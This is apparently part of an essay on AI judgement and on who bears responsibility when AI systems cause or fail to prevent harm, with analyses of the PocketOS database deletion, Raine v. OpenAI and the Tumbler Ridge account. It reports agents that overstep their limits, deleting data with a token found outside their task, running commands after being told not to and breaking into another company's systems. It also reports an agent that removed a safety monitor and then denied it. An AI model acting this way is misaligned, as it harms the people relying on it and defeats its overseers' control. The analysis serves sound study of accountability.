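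A model that knows what a maintainer would want may not know whether to tell a dying man the truth, so FrontierCode is weak evidence of other kinds of judgement. It is also weak evidence of whether a model can find new rules, because a model usually does well by following a project's conventions and might lose marks for breaking a foolish one, even if it was right to do so. The new sieve in OpenAI's proof about the zeta function comes closer to a new rule, but mathematicians can use rules they already accept to check whether a sieve works, while the judges in the ginger beer case had no such check.

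### OpenAI's instructions for going beyond instructions

AI companies have begun to rely on their models' judgement. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. OpenAI organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

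This gives a model limited freedom. OpenAI wrote in an earlier explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that benefiting humanity was its own goal and not one it wanted models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Under the revised Spec, which keeps the chain of command, models should use judgement mainly to interpret their instructions and to decide what to do when the instructions don't cover a situation, and much less to decide whether to obey them.

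*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI on two ways a model can misinterpret instructions. A model that takes them literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the person's. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret sending it, but it should not treat that guess as the user's decision. OpenAI wants models to read OpenAI's own instructions, including those in the Spec, in the same way.

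OpenAI has run into the rule regress in practice. It has written instructions for interpreting instructions, and a model has to interpret those too. Examples can help where further rules can't, which is why lawyers learn from cases. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in a hard case.

The Spec is evidence of what OpenAI wants from its models, which may fall short of it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them. Constantin (2026) mentions in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Better judgement about what instructions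 mean might not have prevented that, because an agent could understand what a monitor is for and still remove it and lie about it.

One of the five values is called care, but OpenAI means something more modest by it than Smith does. Newsroom America describes it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, all of which a hotel receptionist can do for a guest she dislikes.

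### What could show that a system cares

Smith's demand for commitment has two parts that need different evidence. The easier part to investigate is whether a system holds its representations answerable to the world, and his coffee cup example suggests how. Researchers could give an AI agent a furniture company's stock records, which show that a warehouse contains minus forty chairs. An agent that only manipulates its inputs may copy the figure into its report, but one that treats the records as being about chairs will suspect a mistake and look for it, and may find that somebody entered a sale twice.

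The researchers could then make the mistake harder to find by putting it in the agent's own earlier work, or in the categories the records use. For example, the records might list every chair as either sold or in stock, when the missing ones are on loan to a theatre. If an agent regularly noticed such mistakes in settings unlike those it had trained on, that would be good evidence that it treats the world as the authority, while repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the total looked right would be good evidence against this.

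It would also help to know whether a system sticks to the truth when people would prefer something else. In its new Spec, OpenAI tells its models to approach questions objectively by default and not to take a side just because they think the user wants to hear it. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same question many times, changing only what the user seems to hope for. If the answers change with those hopes, the model is deferring to the user rather than the facts. Many people would fail this test too, so we should expect degrees of success.

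It is much harder to find out whether anything is at stake for the system itself. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it was trained on text by people who cared about things and would probably produce similar words whether or not it cared. Smith's talk of real threats doesn't settle the matter either. A robotic lawnmower is vulnerable to its battery running down, but hardly anyone thinks it cares about that.

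Evidence from inside a model might be better. Researchers could look for a state that appears whenever things go badly by the system's own standards, then check whether the same state guides its behaviour in many unrelated tasks. They could also suppress the state to see whether the system stopped correcting its mistakes. Positive results would show that something in the system functions partly as caring does in people. A sceptic could accept this and still deny that anything matters to the system, and it isn't clear what further experiment would change the sceptic's mind.

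Before calling for that experiment, we should ask whether caring affects how well anyone makes decisions. The example of the babysitter who shuts the window suggests that it does. If so, systems that don't care should keep failing in cases nobody foresaw. If they stop failing, we would have to conclude either that they have come to care or that good decisions don't require caring. Smith could correctly reply that a system may do well on every case so far and still go badly wrong on the next, but the same applies to babysitters.

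If caring makes no difference to how well anyone decides, it is hard to see why intelligence should require it. Caring may still matter for friendship, and perhaps for whether it makes sense to blame someone.

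## Who is responsible for harm an AI system causes

If only someone who can care about an outcome can fairly be blamed for it, an AI system might do serious harm without being to blame. We would then usually look for a person who was, but some philosophers argue that we will not always find one.

### The responsibility gap

Whoever controls an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, says that a manufacturer explains in a manual how its machine will behave, and anyone who then uses the machine takes over both control and responsibility. Even a candle has such a manual, though it doesn't need to be written down. If you burn your house down with a candle that works normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

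Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that adjust to the traffic in the building, for example by waiting at the 34th floor during a conference there. Suppose they leave an executive stranded for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since they left the factory. It also couldn't have removed every such error beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

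Matthias argues that programmers have gradually lost control. They can check every line of a program they write themselves, but they can only test how a neural network behaves, because what it has learned is spread across a mass of numbers. If the network keeps learning after delivery, those tests soon go out of date. Users can't always supervise such a system either. Nobody could direct sixteen lifts on ninety floors as fast as software does, and a remote clinic may use a program to diagnose lung cancer because it has no pathologist to check the results.

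Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its software selected the soldiers for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not through a targeting error. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whether we should charge the programmers, the commanding officer or the aircraft.

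Sparrow doesn't blame the programmers unless they were negligent. If they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. The more the aircraft learns from experience, the less its choices depend on its programmers, and we don't hold parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow thinks that blaming the officer also eventually becomes unfair if the aircraft really chooses its own targets. Officers who order artillery fire do answer for shells that land in the wrong place, but shells don't choose their targets. He doesn't hold the aircraft responsible either, because nobody could punish it.

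Matthias and Sparrow's argument has three premises:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system causes harm, sometimes no human being had enough control or foresight.
3. The system itself is not a fit object of blame.

So nobody is to blame for some of the harm AI systems cause. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for killing them. Matthias thinks people will not give up learning machines, so morality and the law will have to change.

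However, a harm can be nobody's fault without leaving a responsibility gap. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we call it an accident. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. There is a responsibility gap only if blame seems called for and nobody meets the conditions for it, which is more plausible for Sparrow's bombing than for Matthias's late lift.

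### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can be responsible for a harm they could neither control nor foresee. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver is morally answerable because he caused the death and because anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against such accidents. The child's parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if he can only say that he did his best and it wasn't enough.

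Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason remains even when we fail to act on it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today because the car has broken down still has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. The lorry driver had a reason to keep the child safe. He can no longer do that, so he has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes facing the parents. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, we could blame him for that.

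AI accidents usually involve several people. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road is clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for all of it, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people contribute. The same goes for testers, regulators and anyone else who contributed and had a duty to guard against crashes. Someone whose faulty backup system would have crashed the car, but never switched on, does not have to answer for the crash because they did not cause it.

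Kiener therefore thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This addresses one of Sparrow's concerns well, that grieving relatives deserve to know who is responsible for a death and why it happened. But Kiener defines responsibility as answerability, while the argument for the gap is about blame. Sparrow could agree that the programmers and the officer owe the relatives an explanation, and still say that a war crime calls for more than explanations from people who all took reasonable care. Having many answerable people may not even produce a good explanation. If a dozen people each truthfully say they did their best, the relatives may learn less than they would from one person who had to find out how everyone's actions combined to cause the death.

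Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) defends a milder arrangement, in which people make themselves answerable for harm by AI systems before or after it happens.

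Accepting blame can't make a person blameworthy. A mother can take the blame for a window her son broke, pay for it and apologise to the neighbours, but she still didn't throw the ball. However, if she knows she will have to apologise for every broken window, she may send her son to play in the park. An officer who must sign for whatever a weapon does has a similar reason to test it thoroughly, and if he doesn't, he is at fault for his own negligence.

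### Choosing, supervising and earlier faults

Other replies hold that people do have the control blame requires. Dumouchel thinks the people who decide to use a system are responsible, because they adopt it for their own purposes. A haulage company, for instance, may buy self-driving lorries to save on wages and avoid limits on drivers' hours. The philosopher Deborah Johnson similarly argues that technology does not create a responsibility gap by itself, because people choose whether to build systems they can't fully control and who has to answer when those systems go wrong.

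Even if people can't manage without such systems, as Matthias would reply, someone still took the risk of using them. He also says that knowing how often a system fails doesn't help, because even if 97 per cent of lifts work close to their best, that doesn't rule out errors. This requires too much foresight for responsibility. A firework maker who knows that one rocket in five hundred explodes on the ground can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know which one it would be. He knew enough to print a warning or stop selling them, and Matthias accepts in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers.

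The philosopher Sven Nyholm compares people who use automated systems to supervisors. A head chef gives the orders, can stop the work and has to answer for the food, even though she doesn't control every movement her cooks make. The comparison fits a person who watches an automated car and can take the wheel, but it fits less well when software acts too quickly for anyone to intervene. In that case, we can ask who decided to let the software run unsupervised.

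A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it hits someone, but he is to blame because he chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces blame back to an earlier fault. The driver need only have foreseen that he might hit someone, not whom or where. In the same way, a hospital that installs a diagnostic program without checking it on patients like its own can be to blame for a wrong diagnosis, because it knows that some diagnoses may be wrong even if it doesn't know which.

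People may find no fault when they trace a harm back. Perhaps the hospital tested the program carefully, told its doctors about the weaknesses and still harmed a patient in a way no expert had thought of. It is then unclear why blame should seem called for. The case looks like the loss of the vehicle on Mars, and people can compensate the patient and improve the program without finding a culprit. The harm was therefore an accident unless someone took an unreasonable risk, in which case that person is to blame.

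Sparrow would reject this choice because the aircraft selected its victims, and a killing that somebody or something chose seems different from an accident, such as a rock falling on surrendering soldiers. His argument then depends on what it means for the aircraft to choose. He says a fully autonomous agent acts for ends it has in some sense chosen itself, and nobody else is responsible for what it does. This is close to moral autonomy, whereas a weapon with only operational autonomy pursues ends its users gave it. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were enough like artillery for the officer to remain responsible.

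Sparrow expects later weapons to fall somewhere between tools and responsible agents, and compares them to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions in battle, so their commander doesn't control them, but they don't understand enough to be responsible themselves. Sparrow thinks this leaves nobody responsible for the people they kill.

Most people would surely hold the commander responsible if he gave rifles to ten-year-olds and sent them into a village. He knows they may shoot villagers, and he isn't excused because they chose which ones. Their immaturity makes his decision worse. Sparrow could reply that we blame the commander for sending the children and not for each death, but few people would make that distinction if their own family had lived in the village.

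Harm caused by an agent does not always call for blame, either. If a gentle old dog, on a lead and with a careful owner, bites a postman for the first time, we would call it an accident, even though the dog is an agent. We would blame the owner much more if the dog had already bitten two people and the owner had let it loose. In both cases we judge the owner by what they knew and did, and the same approach seems to work for AI.

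Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new technology. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, attribute the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we understand AI agency. One is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to blame any of them. The other is whether a group can be responsible as a group.

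The problem of many hands is serious, and AI probably makes it worse, because one product may combine a model, software and data from different companies. It differs from the gap Matthias described, in which nobody had enough control. With many hands, each person may have had a little control, and each may honestly think that somebody else was dealing with the danger.

### Blaming the system

If people are not to blame, perhaps the system is. Sparrow considers this possibility, but he thinks we could punish a robot only if it suffered, and in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Otherwise, docking its wages (if it earned any), locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would not count as punishment. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person. Its death would then matter too, so armies would gain little by sending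 it to die in place of human soldiers.

Floridi and Sanders, who don't require an agent to have a mind, separate accountability from responsibility. They argue that an artificial agent can be the source of a morally bad action, and so accountable for it, even though it has no intentions or feelings and is not responsible. We can censure the agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

These measures are sensible, and people already take them, but they don't require anyone to blame the system. A garage replaces faulty brakes without blaming them, and blaming them wouldn't change the repair. Floridi and Sanders's distinction may help investigators, who can record that the software took the harmful step before they decide whether any person was at fault. But it doesn't weaken the claim that the system is not an appropriate target of blame.

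Christian List compares AI systems to corporations. A corporation has no body or feelings of its own, yet people blame an oil company for a spill. A corporation's boards and committees weigh reasons and can reach decisions that no single employee made. If this process can make a corporation responsible, an AI system that weighs reasons well enough might be responsible too.

The comparison is a problem for Sparrow, because corporations don't suffer. He would have to say either that we never really punish them or that punishment doesn't always require suffering. But corporations have things that present AI systems lack. An oil company owns assets, so it can pay for the clean-up. Its directors can feel ashamed, and it can change its rules and keep to them for years. An AI system would be more like a corporation if it had property and a lasting record, and changed its conduct when people criticised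 it. Until then, holding the system responsible would mostly help its owner avoid blame.

People may still want someone punished for a terrible harm when no one deserves it, which the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls much the same worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots. The public may then settle for a scapegoat, such as the technician who happened to be on duty. Sparrow sees this risk too, and says that holding the officer responsible for everything might be gravely unjust to the officer. The desire to punish doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment, since crowds have sometimes wanted to punish someone even after an earthquake.

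### What intelligence has to do with it

Matthias says in a footnote that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is really intelligent, because the responsibility gap concerns the humans involved. He is right that a system can be hard to predict or control without being intelligent. But intelligence might seem relevant to whether the system itself could be to blame.

Intelligence is clearly not enough to make something responsible for harm, since hardly anyone would blame a bright six-year-old for flooding the bathroom. A sheepdog solves problems that most people couldn't, and we don't blame it as we blame a person. Greater intelligence of the same kind wouldn't necessarily change this, since a seven-year-old who beats adults at chess is no more to blame for hitting his brother than any other seven-year-old.

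Judgement is a better basis for assigning blame. We blame children more as they grow up, partly because they get better at seeing what a rule covers and what matters when there is no rule. A small child who has promised not to hit his sister may think that pushing her is allowed, but we would not accept that excuse from a fifteen-year-old. Dumouchel attributes this kind of judgement to morally autonomous people, who can recognise someone's legitimate claim even if no existing rule supports it. His example is the Good Samaritan, who helped an injured stranger when the customs of the time gave him no duty to do so.

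But even good judgement may not be enough to make an AI system responsible for harm. A system might reliably predict which action a wise person would approve of, just as it can predict which change to a program a maintainer would accept, and still be unable to feel guilt, make amends or lose anything that matters to it. Blaming it would probably achieve nothing beyond correcting it. We do blame a swindler who cheats widows, although he has no real concern for them either. Unlike the system, he understands that he is taking something from people like himself, he could have stopped, and he has a life that our anger can affect.

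A system's intelligence and judgement also affect how much we should blame the people around it. If you leave a competent colleague in charge of the office and she makes a strange mistake, you have a better excuse than if you had left a new trainee in charge. Evidence that a system has good judgement likewise gives its users a better excuse. Intelligence without equally good judgement weakens their excuse, because a clever system can find ways round obstacles that would stop a simpler one, so people need to be more careful about giving it access to important things.

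### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both give that date. The agent came with Cursor, a coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

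According to a post by the company's founder, Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where programmers try out changes before customers see them. It found a mismatch in some login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for a token, a kind of digital key, and found one in a file unrelated to its job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single command that deleted the volume, along with the live data and its backups, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

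The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the data and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

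In Railway's company blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab accepts that a deletion sent directly by software took effect at once, although someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. He disputes Crane's statement that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. He says narrower tokens existed but this one had the widest access possible, and he concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. He also says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

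Nobody at any of the four companies asked for the deletion or knew about it in time to stop it. If blame required control of that particular act, this would be a responsibility gap. But each company controlled something that could have prevented the loss or made it less likely:

| Company | What it could have changed | What it had reason to expect | What counts in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model maker | How readily the model takes drastic steps without asking | Models sometimes break instructions | It did not choose the token or the backup arrangements |
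| Cursor, the tool vendor | Whether its tool blocks destructive commands | Its agents had deleted users' files before, according to Crane | Its standing instructions warned against destructive commands |
| PocketOS, the customer | Which tokens the agent could reach, and whether a recent copy existed elsewhere | An agent may use any token it can read | It had set safety rules, and says nobody warned it how much the token allowed |
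| Railway, the cloud provider | Whether software could delete a volume instantly | Customers were connecting AI agents to its service | It offered narrower tokens and recovered the data |

On these facts, Railway and PocketOS bear the most responsibility. Railway had already built a delay into its website, so it had seen the need for one, and it gave software the same delay within days of the deletion. It was also encouraging customers to connect AI agents, and Crane says it had promoted a service for this the day before. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could find it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says he didn't know what the token allowed, but other businesses depended on his company's data, so he had a strong reason to find out. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane complains the warning was hard to find.

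Cursor and Anthropic are harder to assess from what is public. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and he lists earlier failures, including one in December 2025 in which an agent kept running commands after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". If those reports are accurate, Cursor had good reason to know that written instructions were not enough. Anthropic could also expect its model to do damage sometimes, but whether it took reasonable care depends on how it trained and tested the model, which neither Crane nor Railway describes. Crane left the model maker's responsibility for a later article.

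Kiener's idea of answerability applies to all four companies if the model maker and tool vendor also had a duty to guard against such losses. Railway published an explanation, and Crane explained himself to his customers and the public. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. The rental firms could reasonably expect a statement from each, whether or not either company was at fault.

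When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, but the agent wrote that this was "far worse", so the rule's purpose plainly covered it. That judgement was sound, but the agent made it only after deleting the volume.

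Crane treats this message as a confession. It may be accurate, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action whether or not the explanation describes the real cause. The message also can't provide everything Kiener expects of an answer, such as an assurance to the victims that the speaker shares their values and will take care in future. Changing the model's instructions or training, or limiting its access, might make it more careful, but an apology from the agent doesn't commit anyone to these changes.

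Suppose PocketOS had given the agent a token that worked only in staging, Railway had delayed the deletion and everyone had kept sensible backups. The agent might still have done something no one expected, and perhaps nobody would have been to blame, leaving a responsibility gap. But Crane would probably have lost an afternoon rather than three months of bookings. People may be able to limit the damage a learning system can do even when they cannot predict its behaviour. Matthias and Sparrow pay too little attention to this kind of control.

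Harm also becomes easier to foresee as incidents accumulate. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. After several such reports, a company that lets an agent delete important files without a check can hardly claim that the loss was unforeseeable.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

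In a more serious incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Responsibility is less divided here than in the PocketOS case. OpenAI owned the agents and ran the test, so it can't blame a customer for choosing the wrong settings. Hugging Face also hadn't chosen to let an agent work on its systems.

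Failing to foresee what the agents would do would be a weak excuse for OpenAI, because it was running a test, and people test a system partly because they don't know how it will behave. A chemist who mixes two substances to see whether they explode can't excuse herself by saying the explosion surprised her, because she should have used a strong container and stood well back. How much OpenAI is to blame therefore depends on how well it contained and monitored the agents, given what it knew about their abilities.

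### When software goes "rogue"

Descriptions of such incidents can obscure the human decisions involved. Crane writes that the PocketOS agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". The title of Railway's post refers to what "your AI wants", and the post says that the agent decided to delete the volume, then calls the agent a next-word predictor that did what such machines do. The changes Railway made to its service are better evidence of what went wrong than these descriptions.

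Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, shares Timaite and Castelle's concern that such language can shift blame away from companies. An agent may work out its own steps, but people choose the model, write its instructions, connect it to other systems and decide when it must ask permission. Brinsa imagines an employee who asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The employer has given the agent access to customer records and email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the reply reveals private information, the employee's request explains little of what happened.

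Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, objected in September to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when companies had claimed an AI system was out of control, the records later showed it had done what it was told. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent doesn't fit that description, because it broke its written rules. But it stayed within the access the token gave it.

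Refusing to call the software an agent could also hide important facts. If PocketOS had said only that a command deleted its database, readers might have assumed that an employee typed it. They would have missed what matters most to other users, that the software chose the step itself and looked for the means to carry it out. Saying that an agent did something excuses the people responsible for it only if we stop there. When people hear that a dog bit the postman, they don't assume that the owner is blameless, and they still ask who left the gate open.

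## Who is responsible for harm an AI system fails to prevent

The PocketOS agent caused harm by sending a command. In other cases, people complain that an AI system did nothing, as when a car's warning device doesn't sound before a crash, or a chatbot doesn't try to stop a user who has described a plan to hurt people. Responsibility is harder to assign in these cases, because many people and things fail to prevent any harm that occurs.

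### When doing nothing is an omission

Suppose your neighbour promises to feed your cat while you are away, and forgets. The cat would not have gone hungry if she had fed it. It would not have gone hungry if the postman or the prime minister had fed it either, but you have no complaint against them. Only the neighbour's failure meets three conditions:

- Ability: she had your key, and there was food in the cupboard.
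- Opportunity: she was at home that week and knew the cat needed feeding.
- Expectation: she had promised, so you were entitled to rely on her.

"Expect" can mean to predict something or to hold someone to what they owe you. If she also forgot last year, you may expect her to forget again in the first sense and still expect her to remember in the second. Her failure is an omission because she owed it to you to remember. We only make predictions about a kettle, so its failure to boil is not an omission in this sense.

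Actions raise fewer of these questions. If the neighbour runs over the cat, she has harmed it whether or not she promised anything. An action also usually leaves a trace, such as a command in a log. To show that an omission made a difference, we have to work out what would have happened if the person had acted, which nobody can observe.

### The smoke alarm and the lifeguard

When a smoke alarm stays silent during a kitchen fire, an investigator looks for a flat battery, a faulty sensor or an alarm in the wrong room. Each of these causes can be traced to someone, such as the tenant who ignored the low-battery warning, the manufacturer or the landlord, and none of the responsibility falls on the alarm itself.

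A lifeguard who looks at his phone while a child drowns is responsible for failing to act, because he could have looked up, knew why he was there and had agreed to watch. He is responsible even if the pool's manager is also at fault for making him work eleven hours without a break.

AI systems fall between an alarm and a lifeguard. A system is closer to a lifeguard if its job is to watch for harm. Nobody relies on a recipe chatbot to notice a heart attack, but a hospital may buy a monitoring program so that its nurses can do other things, and the nurses then rely on it. A system is also closer to a lifeguard if it can intervene. A chatbot can urge a user to call a doctor, but it can't call one itself unless somebody has connected it to a telephone.

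Who is responsible depends most on how much discretion the system has. A smoke alarm that stays silent above its set smoke level is faulty. But a system that has to judge whether a situation is dangerous can work as its makers intended and still judge wrongly, as a lifeguard may think a drowning child is playing. An investigator won't find a broken part that explains such a mistake.

| | Has the job of watching for harm | Can intervene | Has discretion |
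|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | Yes | Only by sounding | No |
| Program that flags worrying accounts | Yes | Only by alerting reviewers | A little |
| Chatbot talking to a distressed user | In part, through its training | Only in what it writes | Some |
| AI agent with access to the web | Usually not | Yes, even by contacting strangers | A lot |
| Lifeguard | Yes | Yes | A lot |

A company could give an AI agent all three features by having it watch a pool's cameras and letting it decide when to sound the alarm. If a child then drowned, we could reasonably say that the agent failed to act. People already assign some responsibility to simpler warning devices after a crash. But the agent could no more feel guilt or make amends than one that had caused harm by acting, so blaming it would make no more sense. This need not leave a responsibility gap, because people gave the agent its job, access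 and discretion. For example, a manager who replaces a lifeguard with software has to answer for whether the software was good enough.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that when he wrote about leaving a sign of his plan where his family might find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards, violating its terms of use.

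ChatGPT could not have telephoned his parents, but it could have refused to discuss his plan and kept urging him to tell them. If the allegation about the sign is true, ChatGPT also discouraged him from getting help elsewhere, which is worse than failing to help. A chatbot answers every message, so when it fails to help, it has usually written something else instead. Its omissions are therefore harder to separate from its actions than those of an alarm that fails to sound.

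The hundred referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but only up to a point. When someone doesn't act on repeated referrals, the system should respond in a different way.

OpenAI's own alleged omission is different, because only the company could have arranged for a person to act on the flags. If nobody there read them, no employee knowingly ignored the boy, but OpenAI would still have to explain why it had a program to detect danger but nobody to respond.

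OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that parents can link their account to their teenager's, and that OpenAI may notify them if its system and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Because OpenAI can now alert some families, it would have less excuse for failing to do so in a clear case. However, a company can't avoid responsibility simply by never building the means to help, just as a pool owner can't excuse a drowning by saying they never hired a lifeguard.

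Other families have brought similar cases. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined several mental health cases into one proceeding, and cautions that initial filings often leave out relevant facts. That is a good reason to wait for the evidence before blaming OpenAI, but it doesn't justify OpenAI delaying an explanation of what its monitoring did.

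### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an eighteen-year-old allegedly killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then six people at the local secondary school, five of them children. She also died, apparently by suicide (account of the attack from The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police about her.

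OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The user opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for finding people who came back after a ban, but it discovered this account only after her name became public.

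According to The Straits Times, survivors and families who are suing OpenAI allege that the company's safety team recommended telling the police and that its leaders overruled the team to protect OpenAI's reputation. They say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, denied that Lehane was involved.

On either view, the detection system worked in June 2025. It was like a smoke alarm that sounds, after which the people in the control room decide not to call the fire brigade. The system's clearest failure was missing the second account, and OpenAI is responsible for that as a manufacturer is for a faulty alarm. It is less clear what ChatGPT itself failed to do. A lawyer for the survivors says it was helping to plan murders, which would be an action rather than an omission, and O'Leary's letter doesn't describe its replies.

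Much of the legal argument concerns whether OpenAI's silence meets the conditions for an omission. British Columbia's government, which sued in September, asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This claim about ability is hard to prove, because officers might have visited, found nothing and left. But people can have a duty to try even when success is uncertain. For example, a lifeguard should dive in for a swimmer who may already be past saving.

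OpenAI has used the other two conditions in its defence against a lawsuit over a different shooting, at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Neither claim would be as convincing about Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's reviewers had already examined the account, and under the company's own procedure they were supposed to consider referring it to the police, so OpenAI had accepted that warning the police was sometimes its job.

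No court has settled who is responsible when an AI system fails to prevent harm. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases. Proctor (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the company's lawyers argue the cases belong in British Columbia. That argument is about where to hold the trial, so OpenAI could win it without showing that it was right to stay silent.

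Knowing about the attack makes it easy to judge the reviewers harshly. To judge them fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts looked just as worrying but led to no harm, and OpenAI has not published that number. If the reviewers carefully applied the rule they had, the rule deserves more criticism than they do. If people who had read the messages wanted to call the police and executives stopped them to protect the company's image, those executives are to blame, even if a call might not have prevented the attack.

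The rule had an obvious weakness, because someone may plan an attack for months, and an attack eight months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, and O'Leary says the company would refer the same account today. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not reporting the account. In a letter written about two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months ago", so it seems to have begun before the attack. That raises a further question about omission, because OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned.

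### A false tip to the police

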